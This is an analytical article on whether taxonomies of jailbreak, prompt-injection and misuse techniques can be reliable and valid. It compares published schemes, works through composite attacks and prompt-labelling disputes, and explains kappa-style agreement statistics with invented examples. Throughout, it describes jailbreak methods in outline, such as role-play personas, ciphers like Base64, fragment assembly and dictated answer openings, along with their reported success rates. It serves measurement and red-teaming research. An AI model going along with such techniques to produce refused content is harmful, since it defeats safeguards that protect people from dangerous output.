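# Can taxonomies of jailbreak and misuse techniques be made reliable and valid?

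## Attack taxonomies, reliability and validity

A jailbreak is an input meant to make an AI model produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with a poisoning. Users have found many techniques, including asking the model to speak as a character who has no rules, putting the request into a cipher, and hiding it in a long, innocent-looking document. Researchers, security firms and standards bodies name these techniques and sort them into types. An attack taxonomy is a set of defined types. It is often a tree, in which broad families divide into narrower categories, and the categories at the lowest level are called leaves.

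Classifying jailbreak and misuse techniques matters because people act on the labels. They choose test prompts and publish failure rates by type, build filters against particular types, and tell auditors that they have covered every type.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and misuse

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Prompt injection exploits the way applications feed text to a language model. A company that builds a support chatbot writes standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The model receives these, followed by the customer's messages and perhaps web pages or emails that it fetches. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes many weaknesses of such applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. In a direct prompt injection, the user types text that overrides the company's instructions. In an indirect one, a third party plants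 instructions in a page, email or document that the model later reads. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out, and the aim is to obtain prohibited content.

Taxonomies differ on how jailbreaks relate to prompt injections. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, identify a jailbreak by its goal and target (getting past the model's own safety training) and an injection by how it works (overriding a trusted instruction). By these definitions the two overlap, but neither contains the other. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules. A jailbreak sent to a model with no system prompt has no trusted instruction to override, so it is not an injection. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust,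 Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, a paper for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, treat jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection. NIST puts both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections in a larger class of attacks by the system's main user.

Damianakis and Psounis left dedicated jailbreak collections out of their corpus of 444,498 attack instructions because the requests in them had no trusted instruction to override. Maple and colleagues left out indirect injection. The same prompt can therefore be a central case for one group and out of scope for the other before anyone tries to identify its technique.

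Misuse is broader than either. A misuse case is any real or attempted use of an AI system for a harmful purpose, and some need no jailbreak. For example, a fraudster running a fake shop can ask for a friendly order confirmation, which a model would not ordinarily refuse to write. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes threat actors who typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, so the harm may not be visible in any one prompt. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examines another such case, in which the user asks for a harmless task, such as translation or summarization, to be done on harmful text.

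Catalogues of misuse tend to start from incidents. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases its taxonomy of tactics partly on about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and influence operations. An operation can fall into any of these areas whether or not the operator wrote a jailbreak.

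### Hazard, attack and risk

Sorting misuse by harm is different from sorting it by technique, but people confuse the two in informal discussion. Maple and colleagues separate three terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, described by content or outcome, such as violent crime or a privacy violation. An attack is the strategy someone uses to cause the hazardous behaviour, such as role-play or encoding. Risk combines the likelihood of a hazardous outcome with the severity of its consequences. If a user asks a question about weapons as part of a fictional role-play, the hazard is weapons and the attack is role-play. If the user puts the same question into a cipher instead, the attack becomes encoding, but the hazard is still weapons. The risk depends on how likely the model is to comply and how much damage the answer could do.

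*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) combines hazard and attack labels. It tested eight models on 264 plain harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, with and without jailbreak techniques applied. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the techniques. The rise was largest for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, so an attack's success depends on the hazard even though the two are defined independently. A study that reports only one of the two labels can therefore attribute to it an effect of the other.

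Not every scheme separates attack techniques from harmful uses. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) puts prompt injection, jailbreaking, deepfake generation and disinformation operations in a single domain called Misuse. The first two are ways to get output from a model, while the last two are uses of that output. An incident in which someone jailbreaks a model to write disinformation therefore fits two entries.

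### What people use the categories for

If a prompt asks a model to speak as a character in a novel and the harmful request is written in a cipher, the prompt is a composite attack, meaning it combines two or more techniques. Two careful coders (the people or models that assign cases to categories) could categorize it differently, one as role-play and the other as encoding.

Labels first matter when people choose what a benchmark will test. Benchmark builders can't try every prompt, so they sample from each category. Maple and colleagues observe that without an explicit scheme, well-publicised styles such as role-play crowd out less visible techniques that work differently. A scheme with unstable labels does not fix this. If many prompts in the encoding category also use role-play, a builder who draws equal numbers from the encoding and role-play categories is still testing mostly role-play.

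Success rates by type are more fragile than they look. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as having worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test contains 100 prompts that use only role-play, of which 30 work, 100 that use only encoding, of which 10 work, and 100 that use both, of which 60 work:

| Where the coder files the composite prompts | Role-play success rate | Encoding success rate |
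|---|---|---|
| Under role-play | 90 of 200 (45%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Under encoding | 30 of 100 (30%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

The model, prompts and responses are the same in both rows, but the technique that appears more dangerous changes from role-play to encoding. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable. Success rates from two laboratories that classify composite attacks differently do not meet this condition, even if both are labelled "role-play".

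Developers use such figures to choose defences. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families as groundwork for detecting them, and a developer with limited time will reasonably start with the family that does the most damage. A developer using the first row of the table would work on fictional personas, while one using the second would build a filter that decodes ciphers. If the cipher was what got the composite prompts past the model, the developer who worked on personas chose the wrong defence, and may not be able to see the mistake in the next round of figures.

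Incident counts have the same weakness on a larger scale. The non-profit foundation OWASP (2026) publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to applications that use language models, and for the 2026 edition it checked practitioners' votes against incident records. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents, and its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the list on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases.

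That may well be right, but the gap could also come from how cases are labelled. The second-ranked risk is the disclosure of sensitive information, which prompt injection can cause, so an injection that leaks customer records fits both entries. If classifiers file such cases by what leaked rather than how the attacker got in, the count for injection drops even if attackers behave the same way. The published totals don't show how much of the gap comes from good defence and how much from labelling.

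All these problems also affect claims of coverage. If a vendor's only encoded prompts are the novels in cipher, whether it has covered encoding depends on which coder's labels are used. MLCommons says ad hoc testing makes coverage claims hard to justify to auditors and regulators. In the v1.0 paper, Maple and colleagues argue that if buyers, release managers or regulators are to rely on a benchmark, its makers must justify including or excluding each attack and hazard, and list the remaining gaps.

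A vendor can test every category of a taxonomy and still miss whatever the taxonomy leaves out. Damianakis and Psounis found that common benchmarks leave parts of the injection space untested, and that attackers in the LLMail-Inject competition favoured the mechanisms those benchmarks undersample. Finding such gaps usually requires comparing the taxonomy with an outside list. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. The analysis found many questions on hallucination but none on evading human oversight.

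### Reliability and validity

The novel in cipher first raises a problem of reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent classifications of the same case agree. Researchers measure reliability by giving the same cases to several coders, or to one coder twice, and often report kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for matches expected by chance. Validity is the degree to which a category captures the real difference it is meant to capture. For a type of jailbreak, that would presumably be a difference in how the attack works.

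A taxonomy can be reliable without being valid. Suppose prompts are sorted by length into short (fewer than 50 words), medium (50 to 500) and long (more than 500). Two coders with a word counter will agree on nearly every prompt, which is better agreement than any taxonomy of techniques can be expected to reach. But the long category will include role-play stories, pasted documents and prompts with dozens of examples, and the short category will include both ciphers and blunt commands. A defender will learn almost nothing from a prompt's length about why the model complied or what would have stopped it.

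Length might even partly predict success, since some attacks rely on filling a model's long context window. Such a prediction would be useful, but it would not show that length caused the success. If prompts of equal length succeed or fail depending on their content, then length was only correlated with the cause.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a blunter example of the same problem, in which undesirable behaviour is defined as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise but has no bearing on safety. Caban finds a less obvious version in tests of AI agents, where language models often play customers. If the simulated customers behave unlike real ones, a panel of judges can agree perfectly on the agent's scores and still measure the wrong thing.

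Reliability still matters for validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the standard rule for benchmarks, that reliability is necessary but insufficient, and a little arithmetic shows why the same holds for categories. Suppose that every prompt has exactly one right category, and that two coders disagree on 30 prompts out of 100. On each of those 30 at least one coder is wrong, so the pair have made at least 30 errors between them, and their average accuracy cannot be above 85%. Agreement puts no such limit on error. Coders who agree on all 100 prompts may be right every time or wrong every time, and the agreement figure is the same. (The assumption of one right category is doing real work here, and composite attacks are the obvious reason to doubt it.)

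Psychiatry faced this problem decades earlier. Psychiatrists had to sort cases by what patients reported and how they behaved, while the causes were mostly unknown, and two psychiatrists could easily give the same patient different diagnoses. The American Psychiatric Association chose to secure agreement first. In 1980, the third edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM, gave disorders explicit lists of criteria and largely set aside questions of cause. The profession has since had more than forty years to find out how much the criteria improved agreement and whether the categories mark real differences between illnesses. Anyone who starts an attack taxonomy from strict placement rules, as MLCommons has done, is also putting agreement first without yet knowing whether the categories mark real differences between attacks.

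Do different people, working from the same definitions, put the same jailbreak or misuse case into the same category? And do the categories correspond to anything that explains how attacks work or predicts which will succeed?

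## What current taxonomies classify and by what rule

Attack taxonomies differ in what a coder must know to classify a case. Some require only the text of the prompt, while others also require knowing how the developer trained the model, how the attacker produced the prompt, what happened in earlier messages, or what the user did with the answer. Two research groups can therefore both say that they sort jailbreaks by mechanism but use different facts to do it.

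### Language, training and the attacker's aim

Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, sorted jailbreaks by the level of language that the attacker manipulates. They used five levels:

- Orthographic techniques change the script, spelling or encoding.
- Lexical techniques rely on particular words or strings.
- Morpho-syntactic techniques exploit sentence structure, for example by leaving a sentence for the model to finish.
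- Semantic techniques work through the meaning of an instruction or a set of examples.
- Pragmatic techniques use context, as in role-play or persuasion.

A coder can apply Rao and colleagues' scheme from the prompt alone, but its levels overlap. Almost any attack works partly through its meaning, so they call an attack semantic only where meaning plays the "most pivotal role", which the coder has to judge. The overlap also affected how they classified another group's attacks. They list an attack involving poems under both the orthographic and pragmatic levels. They place one combined attack under orthographic, although they assign its three components to the orthographic, morpho-syntactic and semantic levels.

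Those attacks came from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which sorts attacks by the failure of safety training thought to make them work. It proposes two failures. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these goals against each other, as role-play attacks do. The second is mismatched generalization, in which the attacker uses a form of text that the model learned to read in its general training but that its much narrower safety training did not cover. Encodings are the standard example.

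The two failures are model mechanisms, meaning processes inside a model that cause it to comply. Rao's levels describe prompt mechanisms, meaning ways of constructing or altering an input. A coder can see a prompt mechanism in the input's text but has to infer a model mechanism, and the right inference may change from one model to the next. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand requests in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, while GPT-4 could and sometimes complied. The same prompt was therefore an example of mismatched generalization for GPT-4 but mostly unintelligible to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

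Wei and colleagues tested their account by altering the attacks. In one attack, the user dictates how the answer should begin. It succeeded on 22% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the researchers replaced the dictated opening with a neutral greeting. This shows that the opening mattered, but not that objectives competed inside the model. The researchers had no access to the model's internals and called their confirmation indirect. Later papers still use their distinction between competing objectives and mismatched generalization. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines it by considering which domains of language training covers, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalization to explain why combined techniques might get past defences that stop each one alone.

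When an attack runs over several messages, each prompt may look harmless on its own. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts such attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve over the conversation. Attacks with the same label share an objective but can work differently, so the paper records each method's mechanism separately. To assign a label, the coder needs the whole conversation and, for some objectives, must link evidence from separate sessions or from branches of one conversation. Many published methods pursue two objectives at once.

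Some taxonomies change their criterion from one category to the next. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sorts attacks into seven types. One type is defined by the information the attacker exploits (diagnostic signals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to words), another by the attacker's tools (a second language model that writes the prompts), and another by the number of turns. An attack in which a language model conducts a ten-message conversation fits at least two of these types. The paper classifies such attacks by their dominant mechanism. Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark also mixed criteria, grouping some attacks by features of the prompt (template-based and encoding-based) and others by how the prompt was found (optimization-based).

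*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) avoids this confusion by giving each attack two labels. The "search" label records how the attacker generates and adapts candidate prompts, and the "carrier" label records how the prompt packages the harmful request.

Taxonomies also differ in where their categories come from and how fine they are. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived theirs from the features of 17 existing attacks. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, built a tree with 507 leaves from 932 security studies and condensed it into a grid of four targets by six techniques. They use the grid to check what benchmarks jointly cover. They added 106 of the leaves by reasoning about possible threats, and no attacks from the studies fall under these. Including empty leaves makes sense when searching for gaps, but a coder who sorts actual prompts has to draw far more distinctions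 with 507 leaves than with 24 cells.

### Harm and tactics in real misuse

In their taxonomy of real misuse, Marchal and colleagues separated tactics that exploit a system's ordinary capabilities, such as faking a politician's voice, from tactics that compromise the system itself, such as jailbreaking. They classified fakes of people by whether the person depicted is real or invented, whether the depiction is static or interacts in real time, and how the output is used. A synthetic voice that makes phone calls as a real politician counts as impersonation, while an altered photograph of the same politician counts as appropriated likeness.

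They then departed from this rule on purpose. They gave sexual images made without consent and images of child sexual abuse their own categories because of the damage such images do and the way safety teams already handle them. The people making these images may use any of the tactics for faking a likeness, so cases that share a tactic can fall into different categories because of their harm. This is sensible for a safety team, but it means that the count for appropriated likeness leaves out these sexual images even when they use a real person's likeness.

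Nearly nine in ten of the reports that Marchal and colleagues collected involved ordinary capabilities of AI systems. They found only two real-world compromises of the systems themselves, although press reports probably miss many. A taxonomy of jailbreak techniques would not cover most of their cases.

Anthropic trains the safety classifiers for its Fable 5 model to sort cybersecurity uses by harm into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. This is difficult because a request to scan code for vulnerabilities may look the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

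The public security schemes serve a different set of users. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups techniques by the attacker's immediate goal, such as gaining access or evading defences, and lists a technique twice if it serves two goals. NIST's scheme covers attacks across the life of a system. Maple and colleagues describe both NIST's scheme and the OWASP list as risk-centric. They accept that such schemes suit audits and risk registers, but object that very different prompts end up under the same risk, so a tester cannot tell whether a model failed against an encoding or a role-play.

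### The MLCommons taxonomy

The taxonomy that Maple and colleagues published for MLCommons in February 2026 is their answer to this problem. It covers attacks that an ordinary user can carry out in one message, and it sorts them by how the attacker manipulates that message. There are four families with two categories each:

| Family | Categories | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Plain perturbations; transfer perturbations | Respells or rewords the request and keeps its meaning |
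| Encoding Abuse | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas | Changes how the text is represented, or puts it in a rigid format |
| Overt Carriers | Direct overrides; role-play and templates | Openly tells the model to drop its rules, or gives it a persona |
| Composition & Ordering | Content framing and deception; fragment assembly | Arranges the parts of the message so that the whole gets the request through |

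The eight categories divide into seventeen leaves. Plain perturbations, for instance, include small edits to characters and local rewording of phrases.

Maple and colleagues drew up six requirements for a taxonomy that a benchmark can use:

| Requirement | What it demands | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Include only manipulations of a single prompt | A test mixes jailbreaks with poisoned training data, and nobody can tell which caused a failure |
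| R2 | Sort the top level by the way past the safeguards | Encodings and rewordings disappear into one label, such as "policy evasion" |
| R3 | Put each prompt in exactly one leaf | A prompt counts twice and inflates coverage |
| R4 | Use one criterion for each split | Levels mix intent, format and strategy, and new attacks have no clear place |
| R5 | Back each category with prompts that testers can run | Categories stay too abstract to test |
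| R6 | Cover the main families of attack | The benchmark concentrates on role-play |

The same team wrote the six requirements, built the taxonomy, and scored it alongside eight rival frameworks. The team credited its own taxonomy with meeting all six requirements and no rival with meeting more than three, so the comparison mostly shows that the rivals had other purposes.

The construction had eleven stages. The team fixed the scope and the governing principle (stage 1), and chose a single tree over several independent scales because a tree makes placement simpler. They searched academic databases and practitioners' collections for attacks made public between 2015 and 2025 (stage 2) and decided in advance when to stop revising (stage 3). They chose a strategy that combined theory with real examples (stage 4), drafted the tree from existing knowledge (stage 5), and placed the collected attacks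 in it (stage 6). If an attack fitted two leaves or none, they tightened the definitions before considering splitting or merging categories. They alternated between theory and examples until the tree stopped changing (stage 7).

When an attack still fitted nowhere, they proposed a new branch, looked for other attacks that used the same trick, and kept the branch only if it explained something (stage 8). The last stages were to write definitions and boundary cues (stage 9), publish the tree with examples and counts (stage 10), and evaluate it (stage 11). The definitions and cues form a codebook, the written rules that coders follow.

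The stopping rules matter most for composite attacks. One of them required every collected attack to fit exactly one leaf, but earlier choices made this condition easier to meet. The team dropped sources that gave too little detail for unambiguous placement, placed each attack by its dominant strategy even if it used others, and reserved for later versions any prompt that combines techniques with none clearly dominant. Meeting the condition therefore shows that each remaining attack can be assigned one leaf, which is weaker evidence than it first appears that jailbreaks in general fall into exclusive types.

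The documents are somewhat inconsistent about whether a prompt can have more than one label. The sampling plan explicitly called for prompts that combine techniques, and one stopping rule allows multiple labels if the designers build a branch that way, but the published tree requires a single leaf for each prompt.

The codebook also breaks its own rule that membership should depend only on observable properties of the prompt. It defines a plain perturbation as one that an attacker edits by hand for a particular request, and a transfer perturbation as one that comes from automated rewriting or sustained probing and is meant for reuse. But a handmade paraphrase and an automated one can be word for word the same. A benchmark builder who knows how a prompt was produced can label it correctly, while an analyst who finds it in a company's logs may have no way to tell which kind it is.

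Maple and colleagues kept the taxonomy unchanged for version 1.0 of the benchmark. They implemented twelve attacks, covering at least one leaf from each category, and assigned each attack to one leaf by its dominant mechanism. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation were between 12.0% and 14.9%. Maple and colleagues suggest that the rate for encodings may be low partly because some models could not decode the prompts. If so, the label identifies the technique correctly, but the success rate is weak evidence of how well those models would refuse a request they understood.

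### One prompt in seven schemes

Suppose a user, in a single message, asks a model to play a retired burglar in a crime novel. The user encodes the most sensitive words and splits the request into pieces for the model to put together.

| Scheme | Where the prompt goes | What the coder has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Pragmatic for the role; orthographic for the code and the fragments | Whether to record both levels or decide which matters more |
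| Wei and colleagues | Competing objectives for the role; mismatched generalization for the code and the fragments | Which failure, if either, made this model comply |
| Maple and colleagues | Overt Carriers, Encoding Abuse, or Composition & Ordering | Whether one technique dominates; if none does, the prompt has no place yet |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Impersonation for the role; obfuscation for the code and probably the fragments | Which family best describes the whole prompt |
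| *Jailbreak Foundry* | A search label, plus a carrier label for either the fictional context or the obfuscation | How the attacker arrived at the prompt, and which carrier to name |
| Marchal and colleagues | Jailbreaking or prompt injection | Whether the attacker removed the model's restrictions altogether or only steered one answer |
| NIST | Attacks by the system's main user | Nothing about the technique |

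NIST's class is the easiest to apply because it does not distinguish between role-play, codes and fragments, but a developer needs to know those differences to choose a defence. Marchal's scheme does not distinguish between them either. It defines jailbreaking as dismantling a model's safeguards entirely, and prompt injection as steering the model towards a harmful output from one query, so getting a single forbidden answer may not count as jailbreaking.

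If the user instead sends the fragments in separate messages, the example falls outside the MLCommons taxonomy and inside the one for multi-turn attacks, even though the words, and possibly the model's answer, could be the same.

The MLCommons row depends on what "dominant" means. If it means the longest part of the prompt, the fictional role is probably dominant, since the story takes up most of the message. It could also mean the technique whose removal lowers the attack's success rate the most. In an invented example, the full prompt works 60 times in 100, and it works 50 times without the role, 45 without the fragments, and 15 without the code, so the code is dominant. But on a model that cannot read the code, removing it would make the attack more successful, and a different technique would be dominant.

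The MLCommons paper supports both readings. It ties membership to what a coder can observe in the prompt, but it also assigns each prompt to the primary mechanism by which unsafe intent gets past the model's guardrails. Coders can't observe that mechanism in the prompt, so two of them could both follow the paper and put the burglar example in different families.

### The argument over exclusive categories

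The case for putting each prompt in one category is practical. MLCommons argues that when labelling is not deterministic, organisations end up testing different sets of attacks under the same names. Maple and colleagues expect exclusive categories to give clean counts, better agreement between coders, and results that are comparable across releases. They have to assume that most prompts have one technique that matters more than the rest.

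Giving each case only one label prevents confusion between the share of cases and the share of labels. Marchal and colleagues let a case carry several tactics, and their table of tactics by goal has 249 entries for 191 cases. They report that 27% of all cases aimed to influence public opinion, but that figure is 66 of the 249 entries. The share of cases could be as high as 35% if those 66 entries all came from different cases, or lower than 27% if many cases supplied several of them.

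It would also have been easy to fix by publishing the number of cases beside the number of entries. Exclusive categories produce totals that add up, but they record only one technique per case and discard the others, which is how the novel in cipher could lead a developer to the wrong defence.

Giving each prompt a single label does not necessarily make coders agree more than letting them list every technique it uses. Two coders may both notice the role, the code and the fragments in a prompt but disagree about which one dominates. They would then choose different labels, though they might agree completely if they could list all three. However, coders with a checklist have to decide about every technique, including faint ones, and may disagree about whether a polite "please, I really need this" counts as persuasion. Which task produces more agreement has to be measured.

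The best reason for caution about changing categories is that changes can make data hard to compare over time. The first version of the security company Cisco's framework listed prompt injection, which it called goal hijacking, separately from jailbreaks. The second version merged them, as Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains, so anyone who kept separate counts under the first version must now add them together to continue the series. MLCommons avoided such a break between the February taxonomy and version 1.0 of the benchmark.

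But comparing results takes more than a fixed set of categories. The average loss of safety under attack was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of the benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement in models, because the models, requests, attacks and automated judge all changed. Attacks in the same category may also differ more than the label suggests. When a transformed prompt came out invalid, the team replaced it with one from a different attack in the same category, which leaves the results unaffected only if the two attacks perform about equally well.

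Maple and colleagues want to add new attacks without moving old ones, but composites will make this difficult. They now file a prompt that combines techniques under the dominant one. If they later give combinations their own leaves, they must either move the old prompts and break the series, or leave them and have similar prompts in two places. Seventeen leaves make 136 possible pairs and 680 possible sets of three, although attackers will surely use only some of them.

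Much therefore depends on the assumption that one technique usually dominates. Wei and colleagues' results count against it, at least for strong attacks. The four most successful fixed attacks on GPT-4 all combined techniques, and one of them was a popular prompt from a jailbreak-sharing site, so people outside research labs were combining techniques too.

Their figures for Claude v1.3, another 2023 model, allow a sharper test. One attack combined Base64 with two kinds of instruction about the form of the answer. Used alone, Base64 succeeded on 12 of the 32 requests, one of the instructions on 5, and the other on none. The three techniques used separately therefore succeeded on at most 17 requests, while the combination succeeded on 21. So for at least four requests, no single technique was enough. A coder could still call Base64 dominant because it did best alone, but that label would not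 explain why the attack worked on those requests.

Rao and colleagues also write that an attack might often combine basic techniques. The security company HiddenLayer designed its taxonomy assuming that categories overlap and that prompts are likely to combine several techniques. The company notes that malicious prompts may use no special technique and that harmless prompts may fall into an attack category.

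None of this establishes how common composites are. Wei and colleagues built most of their combinations themselves, and Rao and HiddenLayer state expectations without counts to support them. Composites may plausibly be common among successful attacks, since a user whose first attempt fails can add another technique and try again. Failed attempts may well be simpler. The MLCommons corpus cannot show how common composites are, because its rules give each combination a single label or set it aside.

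Exclusive categories are easiest to defend where testers write the prompts themselves. A tester can take a plain request, apply only a cipher, and compare the result with the same request in a role-play. Each prompt then uses one technique, and the comparison shows the effect of that technique alone. An analyst of real incidents must label whatever attackers wrote. When an attack combines techniques, a single label omits information the analyst has already seen, so some researchers record several labels per case. MLCommons itself lists emerging compound attacks under future work.

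## Measuring agreement between coders

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two coders give the same label. It can be high even if neither coder reads the cases. If two coders each label nine in ten prompts "role-play", choosing the prompts at random, they will agree on about 82% of them. *Beyond kappa* (1999), a statistical review, calls raw agreement inadequate for this reason.

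### Cohen's kappa

The best-known correction for chance agreement is Cohen's kappa, for two coders who label the same cases:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, the share of cases to which both coders give the same label. Pe is the agreement expected by chance, the share they would label the same if they kept their overall rates of using each category but assigned labels without looking at the cases. Multiplying the two coders' rates for each category and adding up the results gives Pe. The denominator, 1 − Pe, is the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

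In this invented example, two coders decide whether each of 200 jailbreak prompts uses role-play, and about half of the prompts do:

| Balanced sample | Coder B: role-play | Coder B: not role-play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: role-play | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Coder A: not role-play | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The coders agree on 160 of the 200 prompts, so Po is 0.80. Each labels half the prompts "role-play", so by chance they would both choose that label on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of prompts, and both choose "not role-play" on another 25%. Pe is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

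### When one category is rare

Now suppose the same coders label 200 prompts from a forum where almost everyone uses role-play:

| Forum sample | Coder B: role-play | Coder B: not role-play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: role-play | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Coder A: not role-play | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They again agree on 160 prompts, so Po is still 0.80. But each now labels 90% of the prompts "role-play", so Pe is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11.

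The same raw agreement gives a fairly high kappa in one sample and a negative one in the other, which critics call the kappa paradox. The statistician Kilem Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, cites two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti that describe cases where kappa is low even though the coders almost always agree.

In the forum sample, however, the negative kappa is justified. Each coder marked 20 prompts as exceptions, and they had none in common. Two people each choosing 20 prompts at random would have overlapped on about two. The coders disagreed on 40 prompts, the most possible when each marks 20, so their 80% agreement was the lowest they could have reached.

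The critics' better argument is that kappa can change when the coders' skill does not. Suppose each coder labels 90% of prompts of every type correctly, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 82% of prompts in any sample, but kappa will be 0.64 if half of the prompts are role-play, 0.39 if 90% are, and 0.12 if 98% are. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots the same effect for pairs of equally accurate evaluators and finds that it becomes evident once the common category exceeds about 60% of cases. Two laboratories therefore can't use kappa to compare their coders' skill if one codes forum prompts and the other codes a balanced benchmark.

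Even so, the drop in kappa reflects a real problem with the labels. When half of the prompts are role-play, 90% of the "not role-play" labels are correct. When 98% are role-play, only about 16% of those labels are correct, because mislabelled role-play prompts outnumber the few prompts that really aren't role-play. Kappa measures how well coders distinguish the cases in a particular sample, so it depends on the sample as well as the coders.

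Correcting for chance agreement matters for attack taxonomies because many leaves will be rare. Suppose two coders each assign 4 of 200 prompts to some leaf, and agree on 2 of them. Their raw agreement on that leaf is 98%, but kappa is only 0.49. If they had agreed on 3 of the 4, kappa would be 0.74, so one prompt can make a large difference. By contrast, the correction barely matters across the whole taxonomy if coders use all seventeen MLCommons leaves equally often. Chance agreement is then only about 6%, and 80% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.79.

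One remedy is to balance the sample, as the University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests for people planning a reliability study. But the resulting kappa describes the balanced sample, which may be very different from a company's logs. Another remedy is to report agreement for each label separately. This is twice the number of prompts to which both coders gave the label, divided by the total number of times they used it. In the balanced sample, agreement is 80% for both labels. In the forum sample, it is 89% for "role-play" and 0% for "not role-play", which identifies the problem better than a kappa of −0.11 does.

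### Several coders, missing labels and ordered labels

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two coders. Each case's score is the share of coder pairs that agree on it. If two coders choose role-play and a third chooses encoding, one of the three pairs agrees, so the score is one third. Po is the average of these scores, and Pe is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all the coders' labels.

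Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement between pairs of labels on the same case, and De is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the cases. Every disagreement counts equally when categories are unordered, such as attack types, but larger gaps count for more when they are ordered, such as mild, moderate and severe harm. Alpha also works when some coders skip some cases. But it is as sensitive to rare categories as kappa, and it gives almost the same values in the two worked examples (0.60 and −0.11).

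Gwet designed the coefficient AC1 to avoid the paradox. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, if p is the average share of cases that the coders put in one of them, then

Pe = 2p(1 − p)

Pe is 0.50 when the categories are equally common, so AC1 equals kappa in the balanced sample. In the forum sample, p is 0.9 and Pe falls to 0.18, so AC1 is 0.62 / 0.82, or about 0.76. This avoids penalizing coders for an unbalanced sample, but 0.76 is a strangely high score for two coders who never agreed on an instance of the rarer category. Gwet's AC2 and the weighted version of Cohen's kappa handle ordered labels by giving partial credit for near misses.

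Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, compare these coefficients. Their advice amounts to roughly the following:

| Coefficient | Coders | Labels | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered, or ordered with weights | Both coders label every case |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | Unordered | Every case has the same number of labels, possibly from different coders |
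| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Any kind | Some labels are missing, or the labels are ordered |
| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Two or more | Unordered (AC1) or ordered (AC2) | One category is much more common than the rest |

Geijer and colleagues add that no coefficient is perfect and that researchers may want to report two or more, which should support the same conclusion.

### Three figures for the same ratings

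In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) sent 363 jailbreak scenarios to four AI models, in English and Spanish, with and without images. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), producing 52,272 ratings. The raters judged harm rather than sorting the attacks into types, but measuring their agreement poses the same statistical problem.

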